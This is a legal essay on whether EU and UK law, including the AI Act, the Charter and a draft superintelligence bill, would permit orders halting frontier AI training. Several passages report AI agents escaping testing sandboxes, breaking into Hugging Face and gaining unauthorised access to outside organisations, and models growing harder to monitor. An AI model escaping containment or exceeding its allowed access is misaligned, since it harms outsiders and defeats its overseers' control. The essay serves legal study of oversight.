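# Freedom of scientific research and property rights as limits on halting AI development in Europe

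## Orders to stop AI development and the European rights they would affect

A halting order is a binding public measure that stops the development of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It might be a statute, an EU regulation or a decision addressed to a single company. In Europe, such an order would interfere with at least three rights: the freedom of scientific research, the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property. None of these rights is absolute. Governments routinely restrict business and property, for example to protect food hygiene, and a court hearing a challenge mostly asks whether the authority had a good enough reason and acted proportionately.

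No European court has yet ruled on an order to halt AI development. Predictions of how a legal challenge would end have to rely on judgments about other dangers and other kinds of research. Those judgments fit some orders much better than others, so it matters a good deal exactly what an order would stop.

### What training a frontier model involves

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Each weight takes up about two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights is roughly two terabytes and fits on one consumer hard drive.

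Before training, the weights are close to random and the model produces gibberish. Training software gives the model a fragment of text or code, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, called tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵, operations. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

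No single computer could train a large AI model in a reasonable time, so developers link tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can draw as much power as a town. A large training run takes weeks or months, and researchers do much of their work before and after it. Before the main run, they do smaller experiments to choose a design. After it, they train the model further on worked examples and on tasks that software can score, until it follows instructions and can act as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. They also test the model, ideally in a sandbox (a closed computing environment with no route to the outside), before releasing it to customers.

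An authority could intervene at any of these points, with quite different effects. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so a developer ordered to stop partway through a run can later resume from the last copy. In the meantime it loses time, pays for idle chips and may lose its lead over competitors. An order to delete the weights destroys what the developer's investment produced. It is also hard to enforce, because a copy works as well as the original and it is hard to prove that no copy survives.

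### What the Commission can already do

The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers whose models carry systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can also evaluate a model, through an interface or the source code, if it cannot tell from the documents whether the provider complies or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk that the evaluation found to be of serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

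A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan also notes that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Refusing to answer a request for information can be enough for a fine.

The strongest of these powers, restriction, withdrawal and recall, apply to models that are available to customers, not to a model still in training. The Act also expressly excludes most research and development. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions.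 Article 2(8) would therefore be the first obstacle if the Commission wanted to stop a training run.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and that, in a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both incidents show that models can affect outsiders during tests, before any release, which is the stage that Article 2(8) excludes.

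Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. In November it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

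By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Lawyers told reporters in October that the research exclusion exempts testing. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's best textual argument is probably Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. A duty that mentions development makes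 little sense if the law excludes everything before release. The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission weaker support because it refers to a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an agent breaking out of a sandbox.

If the Commission wins this argument, it could fine a developer for poor risk assessment and might request "mitigation measures" under Article 93. It would be a stretch to read that phrase as allowing an order to stop training, because the same article expressly covers restricting and withdrawing models on the market but doesn't mention training runs. No court has tested this reading. As the law stands in December 2026, the Commission has a fairly clear power to take a dangerous model off the European market but no clear power to prevent anyone from building it.

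### Demands for more

Some of the pressure on the Commission is to use the powers it already has. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three civil-society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with every further step the Act allows, up to removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check, for example, how much computing power a company has used. The EU would need the same ability to enforce a halting order with a computing threshold.

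Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, went further in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries. Pacing, unlike withdrawal from the market, concerns development itself. But a speech gives the Commission no new power, and members of the European Parliament were divided. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics among them noted that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe. This political objection also matters legally, because a court will ask whether an order can achieve its purpose.

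The AI Act is not law in the United Kingdom, where the proposals are more drastic. One, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let the Secretary of State direct data centres in the country to shut down, as a last resort, during an AI security or operational emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, and more than ten MPs from several parties support it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A data centre that trains AI may also hold hospital records and company payrolls, so a shutdown would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI.

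Sobel's other proposal targets AI development directly. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to argue for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel says over 125 parliamentarians back ControlAI's wider call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The government declined to support the bill and does not think a ban is the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

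The Bill's second reading, the first debate on its principle, was due on Friday 13 November. The Commons sat that day, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists other private members' bills first, starting with one on homes and planning. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually come last on Fridays, and if the House runs out of time, a single MP's objection can block one. It is uncertain whether the House reached Sobel's Bill, but the Bill had little chance either way because the government opposed it.

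### The ControlAI draft

The Bill still deserves attention because it is the closest thing Europe has to a detailed statute for halting AI development. ControlAI drafted it with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The text before Parliament may differ in places, but the draft's central definition is nearly word for word the one in the law firm Pinsent Masons' report on the Bill's introduction, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

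The draft defines an artificial superintelligence system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. No developer can measure this ability in advance, and waiting until a system meets the definition would defeat the draft's purpose, so the draft also covers earlier stages of the work.

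Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop such a system or facilitate its development, or to engage in activities with reckless disregard to the risk of doing so. Facilitating includes activities designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. For the reckless offence, clause 8 presumes a substantial risk wherever a person's activities have materially improved one of these skills. Frontier models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so the draft on its face covers much ordinary frontier development, including work by companies that do not want to build a superintelligence.

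Clause 14, read with clause 6, adds a separate offence of automated AI research and development. It applies where AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that they choose or influence the aims, designs or methods without a human having specified or approved them before each material stage. The penalties are the same as for developing superintelligence.

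Clause 7(3) of the draft affects scientific freedom most directly. A person charged with intentional development cannot argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The draft would thus bring research before release, which the AI Act leaves alone, within the criminal law. Clause 7(3) does not apply to the reckless offence, for which the court must consider any extra precautions the person took, unless they were meant to manage the risks of building such a system rather than to prevent it from being built.

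Clause 13 partly addresses justification. It would require the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions that developers must take so that their models do not improve materially in the precursor skills. The Home Secretary would first have to lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament, setting out the threat models, how each precaution would reduce the risk, and the evidence that the precautions are together adequate and restrict no more than the threats require. The assessment would have to be reviewed at least every six months. It would give a court much of what it needs to decide whether the precautions are justified. But the duty covers only these detailed precautions, not the criminal bans in clauses 7 and 14, which restrict far more.

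An individual convicted under the draft could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, clause 17 requires the court to order the forfeiture of everything relevant to the offence that went into the system or came out of it: weights, partly trained models, datasets, source code, hardware, research records and every copy. The court must then order the destruction of this material, except for items it is satisfied have to be kept as evidence or for an investigation. The draft does not provide for compensation.

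It also contains milder measures. A suspension notice under clause 26 could require a person to stop a specified activity for a specified period, with no maximum, if the minister reasonably believes that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would risk contributing to a superintelligence. An emergency direction under clause 29 requires no breach of the law, only a reasonable belief that a system's capabilities have reached or are approaching a level that endangers national security and that the direction is necessary. It lasts at most six months, but the minister may renew it after a review and a statement to Parliament, and must consider each time whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

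### Three model orders

Actual proposals combine bans, notices, precautions and penalties, and a court could well uphold one part and strike down another. Three simplified orders make it easier to see how the law works.

The temporary general suspension stops all training runs above a set compute threshold for 90 days, and the authority may renew it after a review. It applies equally to all developers, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Companies keep their model weights and chips, and may continue selling models they have already released. Von der Leyen's call for pacing might take this form if it became law, with the AI Act's 10²⁵ operations as one possible threshold.

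Under a single-developer stop order, an authority tells one named developer to stop one named training run and keep the model out of use, while competitors continue their work. The authority would presumably act on evidence about that company, such as a model's escape from a sandbox, and the developer can contest it. Emergency directions under clause 29 of the ControlAI draft come closest to this kind of order.

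The permanent ban with forfeiture makes developing frontier models a crime. On conviction, the state confiscates and destroys the model weights and hardware. Clauses 7 and 17 are the obvious template, but the model order is simpler because it bans frontier development itself and doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence.

### The rights and the test for restricting them

Two legal instruments protect the rights at stake. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) always binds EU bodies, and binds member states when they implement EU law. It protects scientific research in Article 13, the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property in Article 17. The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) binds all members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom. It protects property in Article 1 of its first Protocol and covers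 research mainly through freedom of expression in Article 10, but has no separate right to conduct a business. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, interprets the Charter, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention. The rights differ in who can invoke them and against whom.

Under both instruments, most disputes about a restriction depend on whether it is proportionate. The proportionality test has four steps, which would apply, for example, if a town council closed an old footbridge after an engineer found cracks in it and the people who use the bridge objected.

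The council first needs a legitimate aim, such as protecting walkers from a collapse. Steering customers towards a shop owned by the mayor's brother would not qualify. The closure must also be suitable, meaning that it can contribute to the aim. A gate at only one end of the bridge would do little to keep people off. Finally, the closure must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would protect people equally well. If the engineer is confident that the bridge can safely carry ten people at a time, and the council can enforce that limit, closing it altogether goes too far.

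The last step is to weigh the closure's benefits against its harms, since even a suitable and necessary closure can do more harm than good. If the cracks are slight and the bridge is the only short way to a school, removing a very small risk may not justify a forty-minute detour, twice a day, for three hundred children. The same detour is plainly justified if the engineer expects the bridge to fall this winter. Residents can also put up with a month's closure for repairs much more easily than a permanent one, and a council that reviews the closure every month has a better case than one that never reviews it.

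Article 52(1) of the Charter also requires any restriction to have a basis in law and to respect the essence of the right, the core that an authority may not destroy however important its aim. Nobody can yet measure the danger of a frontier model as confidently as an engineer can measure a crack in a footbridge. When the evidence is uncertain, how strictly a court checks each step depends on the court and the right in question.

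## Who is bound by these rights and who can go to court

A developer that wants to challenge a halting order first has to establish which rights bind the authority that issued it. The applicable rights, and to some extent the courts, differ depending on whether the order comes from the EU, France or the UK.

### When the Charter applies

Under Article 51, the Charter always binds EU bodies, so it covers any halting order from the EU, whether a regulation or a Commission decision addressed to one company. The EU would still be bound if it arranged a pause through another international body. In *Ledra Advertising* (2016), bank depositors in Cyprus complained that a rescue deal had cost them money. The Commission had signed the deal on behalf of the European Stability Mechanism, a bailout fund with a separate treaty, and the Court of Justice held that the Commission still had to respect the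 depositors' right to property. The EU also cannot conclude an international agreement that is incompatible with fundamental rights, according to *Field of Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021), the Court's digest of its case law. This rule would apply to an agreement with Canada or the United Kingdom to pace AI development.

Under Article 51(2), however, the Charter does not give the EU any new powers. The official explanations, on the EU fundamental rights agency's (FRA) page *Article 51*, confirm that the EU has only the powers the treaties give it. If the AI Act gives the Commission no power to stop a training run, the Commission cannot derive one from the Charter's right to life.

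National orders are harder to classify, because the Charter covers them only when they implement EU law. It is not enough that the EU has the power to legislate on the subject. The Court of Justice held in *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013) that Charter rights apply in every situation that EU law governs, and in no other. The Charter applied to Sweden's prosecution of a man for tax fraud because part of the case concerned value added tax, which EU law obliges member states to collect. In *Siragusa* (2014), an Italian owner ordered to demolish unauthorised building work in a protected landscape could not rely on the Charter's right to property, because the EU rules cited imposed no duty on Italy in his situation and had different aims from the Italian law.

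A national ban on training runs could fall on either side of this line. The government would argue that Article 2(8) of the AI Act leaves research and testing before release to the member states. The developer would cite the Act's first recital, under which member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises it. But a recital is part of the preamble and cannot override an article.

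Free movement gives the developer a safer way to invoke the Charter. In *ERT* (1991), a case about Greece's broadcasting monopoly, the Court held that a state must respect fundamental rights when it relies on an exception in EU law to justify restricting free movement. *Pfleger* (2014) applied the same rule to the Charter. Austrian authorities had seized unlicensed gaming machines, and several governments argued that the Charter did not apply because the EU had never harmonised gambling law. The Court disagreed, because Austria was restricting the freedom to provide services and needed an EU exception to justify the restriction.

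Most orders against commercial frontier developers would restrict free movement in this sense, since these companies sell access to their models across borders. A French company with customers in Germany could rely on the freedom to provide services even against the French government, because in *Alpine Investments* (1995) the Court let a Dutch firm rely on it against the Netherlands. The government's best reply is probably that a halt to training does not affect existing services and has only an uncertain effect on future ones.

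The freedom to provide services belongs to EU nationals and to companies formed under the law of a member state. An American or Chinese developer can claim it through a European subsidiary, or can sometimes rely on world trade law instead. In a 2020 case about Hungary's new conditions on foreign universities, the Court held that the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty, is part of EU law. Hungary therefore had to respect the Charter when it applied that treaty.

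The Charter would still not apply to some national orders. Two Bulgarian renewable energy companies invoked the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property against a national tax, but the Court held in 2020 that it clearly lacked jurisdiction because the dispute had no cross-border element and no EU rule governed the tax. The Charter might also not apply if a university had to stop training a model on its own computers for its own use.

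That could change if the EU passes a law on research. The Council of the European Union's *Promoting and protecting the freedom of scientific research* (2025), a background note for a debate among member states, describes a planned EU law on research freedom that might also cover private companies. Vasiliki Kosta points out in Verfassungsblog's *Setting the Scene* (2025) that such a law could bring domestic disputes within the Charter's scope.

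### National security

A government that stops a frontier training run will probably call it a matter of national security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", which appears to place the decision entirely outside the Charter.

Several governments argued in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about laws that made telecoms companies keep data on their customers' communications and locations, that EU law did not apply to measures protecting national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. It ruled that the EU directive on privacy in communications covers duties that a state imposes on private telecoms companies, but not measures the state carries out itself without imposing such duties. A halting order resembles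 the data retention laws because it imposes a duty on a private company.

The comparison is imperfect because the AI Act, unlike that directive, excludes most research before release, and it also leaves member states' national security powers untouched. The developer would therefore have to rely on free movement rules, where the Court has been just as unwilling to treat security as a complete exemption. In 2018 it ruled against Austria for giving passport printing to one company without a tender, because Austria had not shown that its security required this.

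A security-based order can be lawful under the Charter. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted general data retention where a state faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", according to its press release on the case, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020). The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, but the state may extend it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review it. A 90-day suspension with a review before each renewal has much the same structure.

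Scholars and national courts have treated the question as open. The article *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the scope of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted". According to *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, responded to the 2020 judgment by reviewing the EU's standards against French security needs and constitutional requirements. A French judge might review an order to halt AI development in the same way.

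Only the Convention and the national constitution apply, and not the Charter, if the state stops a project in its own defence laboratory, if the dispute has no link to EU law, or if the state is outside the EU. A developer then loses less protection for its property than for its research or business, because the right to property has a counterpart in the Convention, while freedom of research has only a partial one and the freedom to conduct a business has none. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect them further. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on property therefore set a minimum standard for the EU Court of Justice too.

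### The United Kingdom

The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 removed the Charter from British law. The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people enforce most Convention rights in British courts, still applies.

A court's powers over a halting order depend on who made it. A public authority acts unlawfully if it breaches a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. The High Court could therefore quash a minister's direction to shut down a data centre, or a suspension notice like the one in clause 26 of the ControlAI draft, if it found the measure disproportionate. It could also award damages.

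No British court can quash an Act of Parliament for breaching human rights. Judges must interpret the Act compatibly with the Convention as far as possible. If they can't, the higher courts may declare it incompatible, but it stays in force. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, made such a declaration about the law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The ruling did not free them, and Parliament replaced the law only the following March. If Parliament enacted the criminal ban and forfeiture in the ControlAI draft, a developer could win a declaration and still face conviction and the destruction of its model weights.

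The developer could then apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the United Kingdom under international law but often take years. The Human Rights Act gives domestic effect to derogations, which formally suspend some Convention duties in an emergency. A derogation would weaken the developer's claim further.

### Who can claim

None of these rights depends on European nationality. The Convention protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction, and its property article expressly includes legal persons, so companies can sue as well as people. In *Bosphorus* (2005), the Strasbourg court examined a Turkish airline's claim over a leased aircraft that Ireland had impounded. A state-owned company may also qualify. The court heard a claim by Iran's national shipping line in 2007 because the company ran an ordinary commercial business and had no governmental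 powers.

The EU courts are at least as open to foreigners. TikTok's parent company, which began in China and is registered in the Cayman Islands, was the applicant in *Bytedance v Commission* (General Court, 2024). In 2021 the Court of Justice even allowed Venezuela to challenge EU sanctions.

For a foreign developer, where the work is done may matter more than who owns the company. Jurisdiction under the Convention is mainly territorial, so an American company has a much clearer claim over servers in Ireland than over a training run in Texas. No one can sue the EU in Strasbourg, because the EU is not a party to the Convention. A developer could sue a member state there for enforcing an EU order. But if EU law left that state no discretion, the Strasbourg court would presume, as it did in *Bosphorus*, that the EU protects rights adequately, unless the protection was manifestly deficient.

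Individual researchers can bring claims in their own names, though it is disputed whether training a commercial model counts as research. They could challenge a criminal ban without waiting to be arrested, because the Strasbourg court accepts that a law can make someone a victim by forcing them to change their conduct or risk prosecution. Private universities can sue much as companies do, while a public university suing in Strasbourg has to show that it is sufficiently independent of the government, as the broadcaster Radio France did in 2003. If an order merely reduces the value of investors' shares, the company, rather than the investors, normally has to bring the claim.

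### Bringing a challenge

Suppose a model escapes from its sandbox and the Commission orders its developer, a Californian company with a subsidiary in Dublin, to stop the training run. The Commission might rely on Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation sets procedural rules for enforcing the AI Act and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. It mentions keeping a model off the market as one possible measure, but does not mention training.

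The developer, as the addressee of the decision, could ask the General Court to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), and would have a little over two months to do so. It could plead its Charter rights, but it would probably start with the simpler argument that procedural rules cannot let the Commission stop training when the Act gives it no such power. Article 277 lets a party challenge the general rule behind a decision in this way. According to a 2024 order in a case brought by Amazon (available on BAILII), the rule must be the basis of the decision or have a direct legal connection with it. Article 5(3) would clearly meet that condition.

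A general suspension is harder to challenge directly. A company can challenge EU legislation in the General Court only if the legislation concerns it directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice has interpreted individual concern so narrowly that a developer would probably fail even if it were one of only five companies above the compute threshold. If the Commission adopted the suspension as a non-legislative act that needed no further implementing measures, the developer would have to show only direct concern.

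Otherwise the developer has to start in a national court, for instance by contesting a national measure that enforces the suspension. That court cannot declare an EU act invalid, but it can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and it must do so if it has serious doubts about the act's validity. A researcher charged under an EU-wide ban could also challenge the ban's validity as a defence.

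Challenges to purely national orders start in the national courts. Those courts apply the Charter where EU law governs the order, and they can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the Charter.

### Reasons, a hearing and secret evidence

The AI Act gives the Californian developer some procedural rights before the Commission decides. Article 94, reproduced in Prighter's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, extends the protections that EU product law gives businesses to providers of general-purpose models. It refers to *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an article of product law that requires an authority to state the exact grounds for an order and tell the business how to contest it. The authority must also give the business at least ten working days to respond before it issues the order, unless the matter is too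 urgent. A model's escape from a sandbox could well be urgent enough for the Commission to act first and hear the developer afterwards. A legislative suspension would come with reasons in its preamble, but companies have no general right to a hearing before legislators pass a law.

If the European Commission wants to fine the developer, its own rules are more generous. It must give the developer at least 21 days to comment in writing on its preliminary findings, and provide the documents they mention with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents, but can't share them with their client. Internal papers of the Commission and the national authorities remain closed, though the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

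The most serious dispute would be over secret evidence. An authority might have learned from a secret source that a foreign state was about to steal the model, or might not want to reveal a technique that defeats the model's safeguards. The leading cases on such evidence concern Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the measure as it applied to him. It accepted that the EU could not warn him beforehand, since he might have moved his money, but found that he could not defend himself because nobody had told him the case against him afterwards.

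The Commission then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept him on the list. He won again in 2013. The Court held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis and is enough to support the decision. The authority has to produce the information or evidence behind the decision. If security prevents disclosure to the person concerned, the judges can examine the material themselves, consider whether a summary would be enough, and give less weight to evidence that the person could not answer. No evidence before the Court supported the allegations against Kadi.

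By analogy, the Commission could keep an intelligence source secret from the developer but could not expect the judges to uphold the order on its word alone. The developer would be better placed than Kadi in one respect, because it could use its own logs of the model's behaviour to contest the Commission's account. British courts can hear sensitive evidence in closed session under the Justice and Security Act 2013, with a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate representing the excluded party's interests.

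### Suspending an order before judgment

Going to the General Court does not suspend the order. EU law presumes that the institutions act lawfully, so the developer must stop training unless the court's president grants interim relief under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU. The president will refuse relief unless the developer shows both a prima facie case and urgency, and may also refuse it if the competing interests weigh against the developer.

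The prima facie test is fairly easy to pass. According to the Amazon order on BAILII, one argument that raises a legal question with no obvious answer is enough. An order halting AI development would raise several such questions.

Urgency is much harder to prove. It requires serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and the General Court restated in the ByteDance case that financial loss rarely counts as irreparable, because money can normally make up for it later. If a developer rents 50,000 chips at €2 an hour each and they stand idle for 90 days, it loses 50,000 × 2 × 24 × 90, or €216 million. That loss is serious, but a judge would call it reparable because the developer can calculate it and claim it as damages. In practice the claim might well fail even if the developer wins the annulment, since the EU pays damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

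Exceptions apply where the loss would threaten the company's survival before judgment, substantially affect its market share or be impossible to quantify. A start-up with a single product and six months of cash would have a reasonable chance of proving the first, but Google would not, because the president also considers the size of the whole corporate group.

A large developer's best argument is probably that it would lose its lead over competitors, a loss that is harder to value in money than the cost of idle chips. ByteDance made a similar argument when it asked to suspend its designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It warned that a market it hoped to enter would tip irreversibly towards others. The president rejected this because the company had supplied practically no figures and had not shown that it couldn't catch up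 later. The argument would be stronger against an order stopping a single developer than against a general suspension, because competitors would carry on training.

A developer that proves irreparable harm can still lose when the court's president weighs the interests. In September 2023 Amazon persuaded the president of the General Court to suspend its duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its shop. The Commission appealed, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension six months later. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Online advertising* (2024) reports that the vice-president accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in a safer online environment. Nothing suggested that the duty endangered Amazon's existence or long-term development. A credible risk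 of a dangerous model escaping should weigh at least as much as the public interest in an advertising archive.

Recent applicants have not done much better. In August 2026 the General Court refused to suspend a demand that Broadcom, a US company under antitrust investigation, provide information (Crofts, 2026, *Broadcom fails in EU court bid to suspend info request*).

Delay is a further problem. ByteDance applied for interim relief on 20 November 2023 and was refused on 9 February 2024, 81 days later. At that speed, a developer that applied on the first day of a 90-day suspension would get a decision nine days before the suspension ended. The General Court took 244 days from the start of the action to give judgment, even though it used its expedited procedure, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) shows. The court's president can grant a provisional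 stay before hearing the Commission, but it lasts only until he decides the application.

National courts can be quicker. French administrative judges have 48 hours to rule on an urgent claim that an authority has infringed a fundamental freedom in a serious and clearly unlawful way. In Germany, a challenge to an administrative order normally suspends it automatically, unless a statute or the authority provides for immediate enforcement, as one probably would for an order to halt AI development. If the national order carries out an EU act, however, the court can suspend it only under conditions much like those the EU courts in Luxembourg apply.

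A 90-day order may thus expire before any court decides whether it was lawful. The case may still continue, because the developer may need a judgment to support a claim for damages or to prevent a repetition. If the authority renews the suspension after a genuine review, the renewal is a new decision that the developer can challenge, but another 90 days will already be running.

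## Freedom of scientific research and whether it covers training frontier models

Courts have interpreted freedom of research less than the other two rights that a halting order affects. Article 13 of the Charter says "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint ..." The first sentence protects an activity regardless of who carries it out, while the second mainly concerns universities and the people who work in them. A company that trains models therefore has to rely on the first sentence and show that training is scientific research.

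### Why "free of constraint" still allows limits

Article 52(1) allows limitations on Charter rights in general, so research can be restricted despite the phrase "free of constraint". Only a few rights are exempt, such as the ban on torture, whose counterpart in the Convention has no exceptions. Other language versions of the Charter, which carry equal legal weight, are also less emphatic about research. In French, it is simply free ("libre").

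According to the official explanations to the Charter, which courts must take into account, Article 13 derives mainly from freedom of thought and expression. Under the same explanations, researchers must respect human dignity, and the right may be subject to the limits in Article 10 of the Convention. Article 10 allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, including national security, public safety, health and the rights of others.

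An order to prevent cyberattacks by an escaped model easily serves one of the purposes in Article 10. An order to protect jobs from automation fits them less well, although the authority could reply that Article 52(1) accepts any general interest that the EU recognises. The Court of Justice has not decided whether only the purposes in Article 10 can justify a limit on research.

The Court of Justice has already limited the freedom of the arts, which Article 13 protects in the same sentence as scientific research. Eurac Research's *The 13th of all EU-r rights* describes a 2019 case in which the German electronic band Kraftwerk objected that two musicians had copied two seconds of a rhythm from one of its songs. The Court accepted that sampling is a form of artistic expression under Article 13, and weighed it against the right to property. It still let Kraftwerk prevent the copying unless the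 musicians had altered the sample so much that listeners could not recognise it. If a record producer's property right can limit artistic freedom even though Article 13 says the arts shall be "free of constraint", public safety can also limit the freedom of scientific research.

### The case of the Central European University

The Court has interpreted academic freedom under Article 13 in only one judgment, *Commission v Hungary* (2020), as Vasiliki Kosta noted on Verfassungsblog in October 2025. The case concerned two conditions that Hungary introduced for foreign universities in April 2017. A university from outside the European Economic Area could offer degrees in Hungary only if its home state had a treaty with Hungary on the subject. Every foreign university also had to teach in its home country.

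The conditions were worded generally, but their obvious target was the Central European University in Budapest, which the financier George Soros founded in 1991. It was accredited in New York State but did no teaching there. The university arranged to offer courses in New York, but the Hungarian government never signed the necessary treaty. In December 2018 the university announced it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna.

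The European Commission sued Hungary. Hungary argued that the treaty condition protected public order and prevented deception, and that the teaching condition helped to guarantee quality. The Court rejected these arguments. It found that Hungary had not shown a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to society, and that whether a treaty was signed depended on the government's political will rather than on how well a university taught. It held that both conditions breached the General Agreement on Trade in Services, and that the teaching condition also breached EU rules on establishment and services.

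Kirsten Roberts Lyer notes in *Academic Freedom as a Human Right* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that these breaches made the Charter applicable. Drawing on Strasbourg judgments, the Court interpreted academic freedom broadly to include freedom of expression and of action, and the freedom to conduct research and spread knowledge.

The Court also recognised an institutional side to academic freedom, as Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, had proposed. Academics usually need an organisation to work in, and the Hungarian conditions could deprive universities of the autonomous infrastructure they need for research and teaching. Kosta also reads the judgment as requiring the state to protect universities' autonomy against threats from any source.

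The Court found that Hungary had breached Article 13 and the freedoms to found educational establishments and to conduct a business. The Court rejected Hungary's justifications for reasons it had already given, so it did not have to decide how serious a danger would justify restricting research. Hungary amended the law in 2021, but the university's main campus stayed in Vienna.

A developer would probably quote the words about "action" and "infrastructure" and argue that AI research needs a cluster of chips as a university needs a campus. But Hungary's law threatened a whole institution, and there was no danger to weigh against the harm. A university that must postpone one training run for 90 days keeps its staff, its computers and its other projects. The judgment is much more relevant to a law that closes an AI laboratory on a pretext than to a suspension that an authority can support with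 evidence.

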